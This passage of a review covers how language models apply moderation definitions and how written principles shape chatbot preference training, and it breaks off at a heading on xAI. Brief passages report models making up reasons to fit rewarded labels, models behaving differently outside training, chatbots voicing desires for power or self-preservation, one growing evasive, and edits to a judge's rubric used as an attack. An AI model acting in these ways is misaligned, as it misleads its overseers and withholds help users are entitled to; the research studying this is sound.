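A model's labels can vary even when the definition stays the same. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label 3,000 tweets using the same definitions throughout, but varied whether the models judged offensiveness and hate speech together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state their confidence. The median kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The choice of model mattered even more. With the same definition,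 GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech on average, and GPT-4o mini labeled 39.8%.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also have a large effect. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote twenty such versions of an instruction for an uncontested task, sorting questions by whether they ask for a number, a place or another kind of answer. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. If an experiment compares one wording of a broad definition with one wording of a narrow definition, a difference in results could therefore come from the phrasing rather than the content.

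### Adding a definition, or a clause

Melis and colleagues reduced this risk by building definitions from interchangeable parts, so each clause was always worded the same way. They tested three fairly small models on three hate speech datasets, using prompts with no definition, the dataset's own definition, or one of the 17 they had built. The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100.

| Dataset and model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
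|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck, Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck, Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Dynamically Generated, Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Dynamically Generated, Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Dynamically Generated, Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
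| Measuring Hate Speech, Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Using the dataset's own definition beat using no definition in only four of the nine cases, three of them with Flan-T5. The last column makes the constructed definitions look better than they are, because the best of 17 attempts will usually score well. Even so, Llama 3 and Mistral did best on Measuring Hate Speech with no definition. Melis and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 may have scored high on HateCheck without a definition because it saw the dataset during training.

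Individual clauses had more predictable effects than whole definitions. With a clause that exempted attacks on a person's personality, ideas or opinions, Mistral's error rate on harmless HateCheck sentences that resemble hate fell from 35% to 23%. But its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spelling rose from 21% to 29%, although the exemption has nothing to do with spelling. The model seems to have become less likely to label sentences as hateful in general. A platform that adds an exception to a prompt should also check posts that the exception was not meant to cover.

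The result also holds for newer systems. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested six structured decision models, which take criteria written in ordinary language and choose among fixed answers, and CoPE, a model trained to apply supplied policies. They ran each model on four datasets, with and without the dataset's definition. Adding the definition significantly raised macro F1 in eight of the 28 comparisons, significantly lowered it in eight, and made no clear difference in twelve. CoPE did worse with the definition on three of the four datasets.

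Scores often stayed stable even though many decisions changed. For the six decision models, adding the definition changed between 3% and 28% of answers. One of them, based on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, changed its answer on 21% of the texts in the Dynamically Generated dataset. The change corrected a wrong answer on 7% of the texts and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 14%. A smaller version changed almost a fifth of its answers on the same texts, but its score moved by less than one point. Those changes matter to the people whose comments a platform removes or keeps, even if they cancel out in the average.

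Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into questions, such as whether a text attacks people for a group trait and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. On three of the datasets, this raised the score in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The answers did show the basis for some decisions. When asked directly whether comments in Measuring Hate Speech were hateful, one model said yes to nearly all of them. The split questions corrected 1,255 of these false alarms, and in 96% of those cases the model had recognized abuse but found no attack on a group. Khurana and colleagues' requirement of a link to a group thus had this effect as a separate question but not as part of a longer definition.

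All these scores measure agreement with existing labels, not whether the model followed the definition. Suppose a definition excludes attacks on men, but raters marked 30 of 50 such comments hateful anyway. A model that follows the exclusion will match 20 of the labels, while one that ignores it and flags all 50 comments will match 30. Adding the definition could therefore lower the score because the model follows it more closely. Paschalides and colleagues also could not establish HateXplain's exact definition, so they substituted Davidson and colleagues' definition. The even split between gains and losses shows that adding a definition doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the labels, but it doesn't show how often the model followed the definition.

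### Explaining reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard case for a written rule, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs used against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers first asked the systems to decide whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory without further explanation, then added definitions of both uses to the prompt.

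The definitions raised F1 scores for reclaimed use by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation model, but lowered them for Llama 3 and WildChat. Agreement with the community's majority view stayed poor throughout, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 overall and below zero for nearly every system on the slur against Black people. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been correct for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only with the definitions.

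Adding a clause to a definition can improve a model's score without improving its understanding of the concept. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in these estimates, since the model had been flagging too much. That probably explains most of the gain, but the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, which should not be flagged, so the clause may also have helped the model tell the uses apart a little.

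The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Models repeated "camaraderie" and "low opinion" from the prompt, and "reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The explanations for different slurs also grew more alike. A moderator could easily mistake an explanation that only repeats the policy for evidence that the model applied it. Liu and colleagues saw a related problem at Meta, where models rewarded only for the right label shortened their reasoning from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and made up reasons to fit the label.

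Chance and Chang ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard with only one prompt and classify them as impossible to steer. But Llama Guard can take a written policy, so this result may reflect how they ran it. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The comparison with the community's judgments is also somewhat unfair to all the systems, because the raters were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and a moderation system usually doesn't have this information. Part of the apparent failure to apply the definition may therefore be a lack of information about the speaker, as in Sap and colleagues' experiment with raters.

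### A rule revision at Xiaohongshu

Platforms more often add exceptions to a definition than replace it outright. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu tested the effect of adding exceptions. They collected 50,000 posts that might stir up hostility between men and women, and expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table shows the share of posts at each risk level that three systems identified correctly.

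| | Medium risk, before | Medium risk, after | High risk, before | High risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with the policy in its prompt | 53.0% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 fine-tuned on labels | 74.0% | 65.4% | 76.2% | 66.2% |
| Lookup of similar past posts | 81.0% | 85.4% | 90.1% | 83.8% |

The prompted model performed worst of the three under both policies. The revision made it worse at the two higher levels and hardly changed its performance on safe posts. The exemptions were probably harder to apply than the original rule because they required finer distinctions about posts that looked the same as before.

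Lu and colleagues' lookup system finds similar posts in a library of 40,000 and takes a vote among their current labels. It adapted well because the library held the new labels. The system avoids retraining, but someone must first apply the new rule to thousands of cases. Putting the policy in a prompt is supposed to save that labor, and in this test it did, but with much lower accuracy.

### The concept a model already has

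A model may do badly with a new definition because it already has a different definition of the concept. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez tried to measure this existing definition. They asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and compared the answers with the definitions used in six datasets. They measured closeness in meaning much as Fortuna and colleagues had done for hate speech datasets, averaging the results of six programs.

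Models whose own description of toxicity was closer to a dataset's definition labeled that dataset more accurately. With differences in difficulty between datasets removed, the correlation was 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset, so the closeness of the two definitions accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The correlation was 0.62 when the prompt also contained four labeled examples. Memorization of the test texts doesn't explain the pattern, since models that could reproduce more of a dataset's text did no better on it. However, the analysis didn't remove differences between models, and a generally better model might both describe toxicity more like an expert and label it more accurately.

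The researchers then looked at the texts that each model had mislabeled when the prompt gave only the name of the task. Adding definitions, examples and other material to the prompt corrected 34.8% of these errors. The additions helped less when the model had been more confident, correcting 52% of errors made with 60 to 70% confidence but only 21% of those made with more than 90%. Asking the model to reconsider over three turns was not much more effective.

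The prompts also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. On average, the nine models were right 80.3% of the time without a definition and 82.0% of the time with the dataset's own definition. Correcting a third of the errors would by itself have added almost seven percentage points, but the average gain was below two points for every kind of prompt, so roughly five points' worth of correct answers must have become wrong.

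The definitions still affected the models' labels, which moved in the expected direction when Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from a different dataset.

| Definition supplied | Accuracy | Shift in positive labels, in points | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | Reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
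| Offensive language | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The models flagged fewer comments when given narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, and more when given broad ones. Their confidence hardly changed, so a platform that pasted in the wrong policy couldn't detect the mistake from it. Casanova and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a fault. A model can be sure that a comment meets a definition without knowing whether the platform meant to use that definition. A human rater given the wrong guidelines might not notice the mistake either.

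One of the wrong definitions scored slightly higher than the right one. Either it was closer to the models' prior, or the raters had applied something closer to it than to the definition they were given. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it, too, counts an answer as correct only if it matches the dataset's label.

### Swapping definitions between labels

Researchers can test whether a model follows a definition or just matches the label's name by making the two lead to different answers. In a codebook for protest reports, for example, a researcher could put the definition of a march under the name "rally" and give the name "march" to another entry. Given a report of people walking through a city, a model that follows the definitions should then answer "rally", while a model that relies on the names or on earlier training will still answer "march".

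Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this on three collections of political texts. They shuffled the definitions ten times, each time putting every definition under a wrong name, and had the language model Mistral-7B label 1,000 texts from each collection under each arrangement. I added the last column, which is one divided by the number of categories.

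| Texts | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Invalid answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, 8 categories | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan, 12 categories | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Party platforms, 49 categories | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The model followed the swapped definitions about as often as random guessing would. It kept the original label far more often, especially for protests, where names such as "rally" already convey most of the definition. The swapped definitions still had an effect. In the collection on Pakistan, almost two-thirds of the answers matched neither the swapped definition nor the original label, which suggests that the conflict between the two mostly confused the model.

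Fine-tuning made the models more accurate on the normal task but didn't generally make them more likely to follow a changed definition. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection's human labels and repeated the swaps. Both models kept the original label more often on every collection, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. They followed the swapped definitions less often for protests, and clearly more often in only one of the six cases, by two percentage points. This makes sense because the training rewarded them for reproducing the original labels. A platform therefore can't assume that a model that becomes more accurate after fine-tuning will follow the next version of its policy.

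Labeled examples in the prompt had a stronger influence. When the researchers added the most similar texts from the training data, with their labels, Mistral's F1 score on the Pakistani reports rose from 0.55 to 0.77. On the two collections with large gains, copying the most common label among those examples produced 74 to 93% of the improvement. Changing the labels on the examples redirected the model's answers, and the model followed swapped definitions much more often when the examples agreed with them. If a platform revises its policy but leaves old examples in the prompt, the model may therefore keep labeling by the old policy.

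In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal" among the three labels for the HateXplain dataset. They scored the models' answers against the original labels with a correlation measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 with the correct definitions to an average of 0.27 with swapped ones, and Phi-3's fell from 0.20 to 0.06. Mistral-7B scored 0.05 either way.

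GPT-4's score of 0.27 with misplaced definitions suggests that it mostly kept to the original meanings of the labels. With equal numbers of texts in each category, a model that consistently applied the misplaced definitions would match the original label on a third of the texts when two definitions were swapped, and on none when all three were moved, so its average score would be slightly below zero. Mohammadi and colleagues, however, take drops like GPT-4's as evidence that models generally give priority to the supplied definition.

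### Overriding a model's own policy

A platform usually keeps the labels "remove" and "allow" and changes where the line between them falls. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, designed a test closer to that situation. They first asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B to moderate health claims and tweets without any policy, to find out what each model would do by default. They then supplied either a more permissive policy or a stricter one. To measure the effect, they defined an override success rate:

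override success rate = decisions that the model reverses / default decisions that go against the direction of the new policy

The denominator is the number of posts the model removed by default for the permissive policy, and the number it allowed by default for the strict policy. If a model removed 200 posts by default and allowed 150 of them under the permissive policy, the rate would be 75%.

| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
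|---|---|---|
| Health claims, Llama | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Health claims, Mistral | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Hate speech, Llama | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 73.4% | 58.1% |

Some of the remaining cases comply with the new policy, although Barreto and colleagues call them "alignment inertia" and treat them as resistance to it. Neither policy requires the model to reverse every decision. The permissive policy on hate speech still bans explicit dehumanization, so a model that keeps removing a dehumanizing tweet is following the policy. The researchers' own scheme for matching Davidson's three categories to the permissive policy shows this.

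| Category of tweet | Correct decision under the permissive policy | Llama switched to "allow" | Mistral switched to "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Remove | 23.3% | 55.0% |
| Offensive | Allow | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Neither | Allow | 74.5% | 88.5% |

Both models reversed their decisions most often on the tweets that the policy now allowed, complying in 67 to 89% of cases, well above the overall rates of 51 and 73%. Mistral's bigger problem was that it also allowed more than half of the hate speech it had previously removed. The scheme is only approximate, because not every tweet that Davidson's raters called hate speech dehumanizes anyone.

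The lowest figure, 10.2%, remains low after this correction. Many of the health claims that Llama had allowed were true, and the strict policy permits those. But among false claims, which the policy plainly bans, Llama changed its decision in only 17% of cases, while Mistral did so in 83% with the same prompt. A platform that had tested its policy on one of these models would have learned little about how the other would apply it.

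Fine-tuning on labels that matched the new policy raised the success rate in two of Llama's four cases and lowered it in the other two and in all four of Mistral's. The same flaw in the measure affects these results. Under the strict hate speech policy, Llama's rate fell from 48% to 21%, mainly because it kept allowing tweets from the "neither" category, as it had been trained to do by labels that marked those tweets as allowed. For health claims, the researchers ran short of training examples, and the permissive set consisted mostly of claims to remove.

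Barreto and colleagues also tried to predict which decisions fine-tuning would fail to reverse. They used TRAK, a method that estimates how strongly each training example influenced a given answer, and expected less influence where the model kept its old decision. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen reversed decision above a randomly chosen unreversed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report an AUC of at least 0.85 in seven of eight cases, but their table shows only six. The exceptions are 0.46 for Mistral with the permissive health policy and 0.75 for Llama with the strict hate speech policy. The link between weak influence and unchanged decisions is still fairly consistent, but it doesn't show which earlier training produced the default decisions.

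### Unnatural tests and old models

A person given swapped definitions, such as the definition of a march printed under "rally", would probably suspect a mistake and might well use the words' ordinary meanings. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, on logical relations between sentences, GPT-4 similarly declined to answer when the definitions contradicted the labels. Keeping the original label in such a case may be sensible. Mishra and colleagues say that their test concerns a new pairing of names and definitions, not a new boundary for a category. Adherence of 3 to 13% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would follow a platform's slightly narrower definition of hate speech.

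Models did better in the tests with realistic definitions, but the results are not reassuring. Models flagged more under broad definitions and less under narrow ones, and they usually reversed decisions on hate speech when a new policy required it. They had more trouble with exceptions, as at Xiaohongshu, and with errors they had made confidently. As with trained classifiers, a fairer test would change only the clause on dominant groups. The label for "White men are trash" should then change, while the labels for attacks on immigrants should stay the same. Counting label changes for both kinds of comment would show whether a model had applied the clause or merely become more lenient. Melis and colleagues came closest to this test by adding clauses, but they scored the answers against unchanged labels.

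The models' age and size are a more serious objection. Much of the evidence about swaps and overrides comes from Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far weaker than current leading models, and Casanova and colleagues tested no models released after 2025. More capable models may well follow an unusual definition more closely. The recent models that Nakamura and colleagues tested did respond to a rewritten codebook.

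Paschalides and colleagues tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but always with the definition in the prompt. GPT-6 Sol reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on the Dynamically Generated dataset, whose definition excludes men and white people. Because no run left the definition out, it is unclear whether the model followed that exclusion or would have given the same answers anyway. On Measuring Hate Speech, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68, while a decision model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.80, so general ability doesn't guarantee a good fit with a particular dataset's definition of hate speech.

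Size alone did not make the older models easier to correct. In Casanova and colleagues' experiments, prompts fixed 44% of the errors of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 31% of those of a Llama model with 70 billion. The model that was easiest to correct was also easy to mislead, and changed 21% of its correct answers to wrong ones when given the Twitter definition of hate speech where it didn't belong.

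## Experiments that change the principles used to train chatbots

Users rarely tell a chatbot how to define bias or harm. How a chatbot handles these concepts depends largely on preference training, in which its developer rewards some answers over others. The wording of the training rules can therefore affect every conversation. This effect is harder to trace than that of a rule in a prompt, because several steps separate the wording from the answer.

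### How a phrase reaches an answer

Suppose a rubric requires raters to prefer the answer that avoids bias, and a user has asked why most engineers are men. Two answers are equally accurate, clear and polite, and both discuss upbringing, discrimination and workplace culture. The second adds that some researchers think average differences in interests also play a part, and that others dispute this. The first answer is better if the rubric defines bias as lending support to stereotypes about a group, but the second is better if it defines bias as leaving out a significant view.

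Most comparisons don't depend on the definition, because most requests are for things like recipes or computer code. A new definition might reverse only a few hundred picks among many thousands. The picks then train a reward model, also called a preference model, which gives every answer a score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the usual formula:

chance that raters prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

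If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores 1.1 points higher, it is 75%. The reward model must also generalize to answers that nobody has compared. From the picks about engineers, it might learn to mark down any mention of differences between the sexes, or only claims without evidence. The picks may fit both rules, which would give different scores to an answer about why more men are in prison.

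Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well without moving too far from its earlier behavior. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how strongly training penalizes such movement. In theory, optimal training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of writing answer A instead of answer B by e^((score of A − score of B)/λ). Suppose the chatbot starts out writing both kinds of answer about engineers equally often, and 75% of raters preferred the one with the disputed view. If λ is 1, the trained chatbot will include that view 75% of the time. If λ is 0.5, it will do so 90% of the time, and if λ is 0.25, almost 99%. Training can thus turn a majority preference into nearly uniform behavior, much as a classifier can turn a split vote into a uniform policy. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the score also reflects many other qualities.

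If a model judge makes the picks, its reading of "avoid bias" goes into every comparison, without other raters' readings to balance it.

### What developers have told their raters

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on data from raters told to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers (Ouyang et al., 2022). The instructions gave examples of harmlessness, such as not using biased language against a particular group, but did not define "biased." Raters prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. OpenAI also chose raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, as Buyl and colleagues note, so the raters may have used opinions they shared with those researchers to settle questions the instructions left open.

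Anthropic left more to its raters that year. In a passage quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the company says it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness. It hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more carefully. More data reduces the effect of careless choices, but if 60% of crowdworkers hold one idea of harm and 40% another, adding more workers only measures that split more precisely.

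DeepMind's Sparrow, another chatbot from 2022, had a list of separate rules, including one against stereotypes, and its developers asked raters about one rule at a time. A rater could report that an answer broke the stereotype rule even if it was more useful than the alternative. Developers could then see which rule an answer broke, which they couldn't learn from a rater's overall choice between two answers. Raters still had to decide what counted as a stereotype.

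In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced at the end of 2022, a model judge replaces people in comparing answers for harm. For each pair, the judge receives one principle, drawn at random from a list called the constitution, and estimates how likely each answer is to be better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. This is true of the list, but how the judge applies a principle may be as opaque as a crowdworker's choice.

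### Written specifications

The leading labs now publish much longer rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) covers two kinds of bias in separate sections. "Uphold fairness" tells the assistant to apply the same standards regardless of demographic traits, so a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same score whether Mike or Maria submits it. "Assume an objective point of view" tells it to describe significant views fairly and give each as much attention as its acceptance and evidence warrant. Users and developers can override only the second section, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay but not for grades that depend on the student's name.

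The document also partly settles the engineering example. Its fairness section says the assistant shouldn't avoid discussing differences between groups, and approves of an answer that lists average SAT scores by ethnicity and mentions socioeconomic causes. This guidance favors the answer that includes the disputed view, but someone still has to decide whether that view is significant and how much space it deserves.

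The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Introducing the Model Spec* presented as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers, had a single default called "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". By October 2025, fairness and hateful content had separate sections. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for misinformation.

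When OpenAI asks the public about the rules, it classifies the resulting proposals as clarifications or changes of principle. A clarification fits the existing principles but addresses wording that could be read another way, so it responds to an unclear definition. A change of principle conflicts with the existing principles and responds to a definition that people think is wrong.

OpenAI uses several methods to train models on these rules. In one, deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of a policy and practices reasoning about it before it answers. The definition can then reach the model as words, not only through labels. Even so, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists four reasons why its models depart from the document:

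- Training may lag behind the latest text.
- It may accidentally teach something that conflicts with the text.
- It can't cover every situation.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

OpenAI tests its models on short scenarios based on the document and reports that newer models comply more often. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their training.

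In the same article, OpenAI considers whether a capable model could work out the right behavior from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but can't decide which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values, and that so short a rule would give the public nothing specific to debate. Anthropic's current approach relies more on the model's judgment. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company's new constitution shifts from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, while keeping a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to produce example data and to rank answers. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says the document covers its mainline models and doesn't fully fit some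 specialized ones.

To measure how much any clause of a specification contributes to the result, researchers have to change the text and train the model again.

### A constitution written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) compared principles from the public with Anthropic's own. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region and had at least some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, off-topic and hateful statements, which left 275.

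Participants fell into two opinion groups based on their votes. To find principles that both groups accepted, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement and kept statements with a product of at least about 0.72. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would qualify, with a product of 0.76, but one with 100% and 50% would not, because its product is only 0.5. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares does give the smaller group a good deal of protection, but it also excludes statements about contested concepts when the two groups disagree on them, which leaves those points up to the model.

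The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge, each beginning "Choose the response that". They merged statements partly because repetition gives an idea more weight when the judge draws principles at random. Anthropic's list, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than bad.

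Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seeds.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
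| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The difference in helpfulness is not statistically significant. The difference in harmlessness is barely significant, and corresponds to raters preferring the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text describes it as harmlessness.

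Some questions in BBQ, the bias test, can't be answered from the short text that comes with them. For example, the text might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them struggled with his phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man shows a stereotype. Under the public constitution, answers were supposed to be "as unbiased and objective as possible", which most readers would probably take to mean impartial between opinions. Training a model to withhold judgment might improve its BBQ score without teaching it anything about stereotypes.

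The results of another test fit this explanation. On questions from opinion surveys, the model trained on the public constitution seemed to decline more often to give a political view, so its answers matched those of every political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. But bias about disability fell by a comparatively large amount, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principles on accessibility may be the cause. Because about half of the concepts differed at once, the experiment can't show which principle reduced which kind of bias.

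The emphasis on objectivity seems to have made the model trained on the public constitution refuse more often on matters of opinion and less often on matters of fact. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why scientists consider it real, while the other refused to answer. The researchers chose such questions to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the two models differ in ordinary use.

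They also trained only one model on each constitution, so another run might have given somewhat different results. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles in their constitutions.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how much detail a constitution needs. They wanted to discourage five kinds of chatbot statement, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. One constitution had four principles for each kind, and the other had nine differently worded general principles about which answer was better for humanity. A model judge applied a randomly drawn principle to each pair of answers, and the researchers trained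 reward models on its judgments.

The most controlled comparison used the same questions and answers and changed only the principles. The general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones for some of the unwanted statements. They did worst on statements in which a chatbot insists on its own identity. For these, the reward model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. The general principles also seemed to work only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

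The researchers then trained three chatbots. The first two learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. The first also learned from principles aimed at conventional harms, such as toxic or illegal advice, while the second learned from the general principles instead. Crowdworkers found the second nearly as harmless as the first, although none of its principles mentioned toxic or illegal content.

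The third chatbot, whose reward model used only the general principles, became evasive. Whether this made it more harmful depended on the definition of harm. Crowdworkers were told to penalize an evasive answer when both answers were harmless, and they rated the chatbot as less harmless late in training. A separate model that predicted how much harm a conversation contained had no such penalty, and it ranked the chatbot as the most harmless of the three.

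The general principles also affected how the chatbots answered a political question, although no principle mentioned politics. When the researchers asked the second and third chatbots whether they would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", both declined to express an opinion. Several principles favored answers in which the AI put humanity's interests before its own, and training may have extended this preference from the AI's desires to its opinions. The second chatbot added that welcoming immigrants is an important human value. Some readers would take that as a political opinion, so whether its answer was neutral depends on the definition of "political opinion".

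Kundu and colleagues warn that their approach has "a potentially huge problem", because it leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity. They expect its interpretation to reflect a particular culture and vary by language and era, depending on the text the model learned from. This matters less for a trait such as a stated desire for power, which few people want in a chatbot. But people on both sides of the dispute over "white men are trash" could say their own rule is better for humanity, so the outcome under the general principle would depend on the model's prior. The researchers conclude that detailed constitutions still give finer control over particular harms.

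### How much vague principles leave open

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much discretion raters have. They examined two collections of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, they had GPT-4o pick the one that better followed each of 21 principles, or neither. They took the principles from the examples Huang and colleagues had shown their first participants.

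The principles conflicted for 15 to 20% of the pairs. For the rest, either every applicable principle favored the same answer or none applied. Even when the principles agreed, the raters had picked the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such picks arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the text and concludes that written principles can differ considerably from the ones raters enforce.

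Both descriptions are too harsh on the raters, who had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had told them to use their own intuitions, so a choice that conflicts with GPT-4o's reading of those principles isn't a mistake. GPT-4o's reading isn't neutral either. When other models chose between answers in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's version of the consensus 9.3% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 15.6%, and GPT-4o itself less than 1%. The raters' figures measure how far the labels are from one plausible set of rules, which is useful to know before describing a model trained on those labels as following such rules.

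When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters sided most strongly with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. Helpfulness's low rank makes sense because this part of the data was about avoiding harm. But nobody had written down that other principles should usually take priority over free speech, and some people would reject that as part of a definition of harm.

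Buyl and colleagues also tested whether training preserved this ranking. They trained reward models on the human picks, used those to train two small chatbots, and ranked the principles again by each model's picks. The table gives the share of principle pairs that a model ordered differently from the human raters in Anthropic's data. A random order would differ on about half of the pairs.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
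|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 14.3% | 20.5% |
| Chatbot before preference training | 69.0% | 39.1% |
| Chatbot after preference training | 71.2% | 43.9% |

The reward models reproduced most of the raters' priorities, but training against them brought neither chatbot's ranking closer to the raters'. Preference training may fail to pass on such priorities. Alternatively, the test may not have detected the effect, because it had the chatbots choose between two finished answers, whereas preference training changes what a chatbot writes. A chatbot might write answers that suit the raters and still judge other answers poorly. Both chatbots were also much smaller than current leading models.

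Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that edits to a model judge's rubric can affect the behavior of a model trained on its judgments, even when they leave the judge's benchmark scores intact.

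## Case reports on the guidelines behind commercial chatbots

Companies that sell chatbots seldom publish the guidelines they give their raters, although researchers who train models on rival principles usually publish those principles. Much of what outsiders know about the companies' guidelines comes from internal documents that journalists obtained in 2025. Some of these documents run to more than 200 pages, and journalists quote the few passages most likely to interest readers, so the quoted rules may not be typical of the rest.

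### xAI's definition of wokeness

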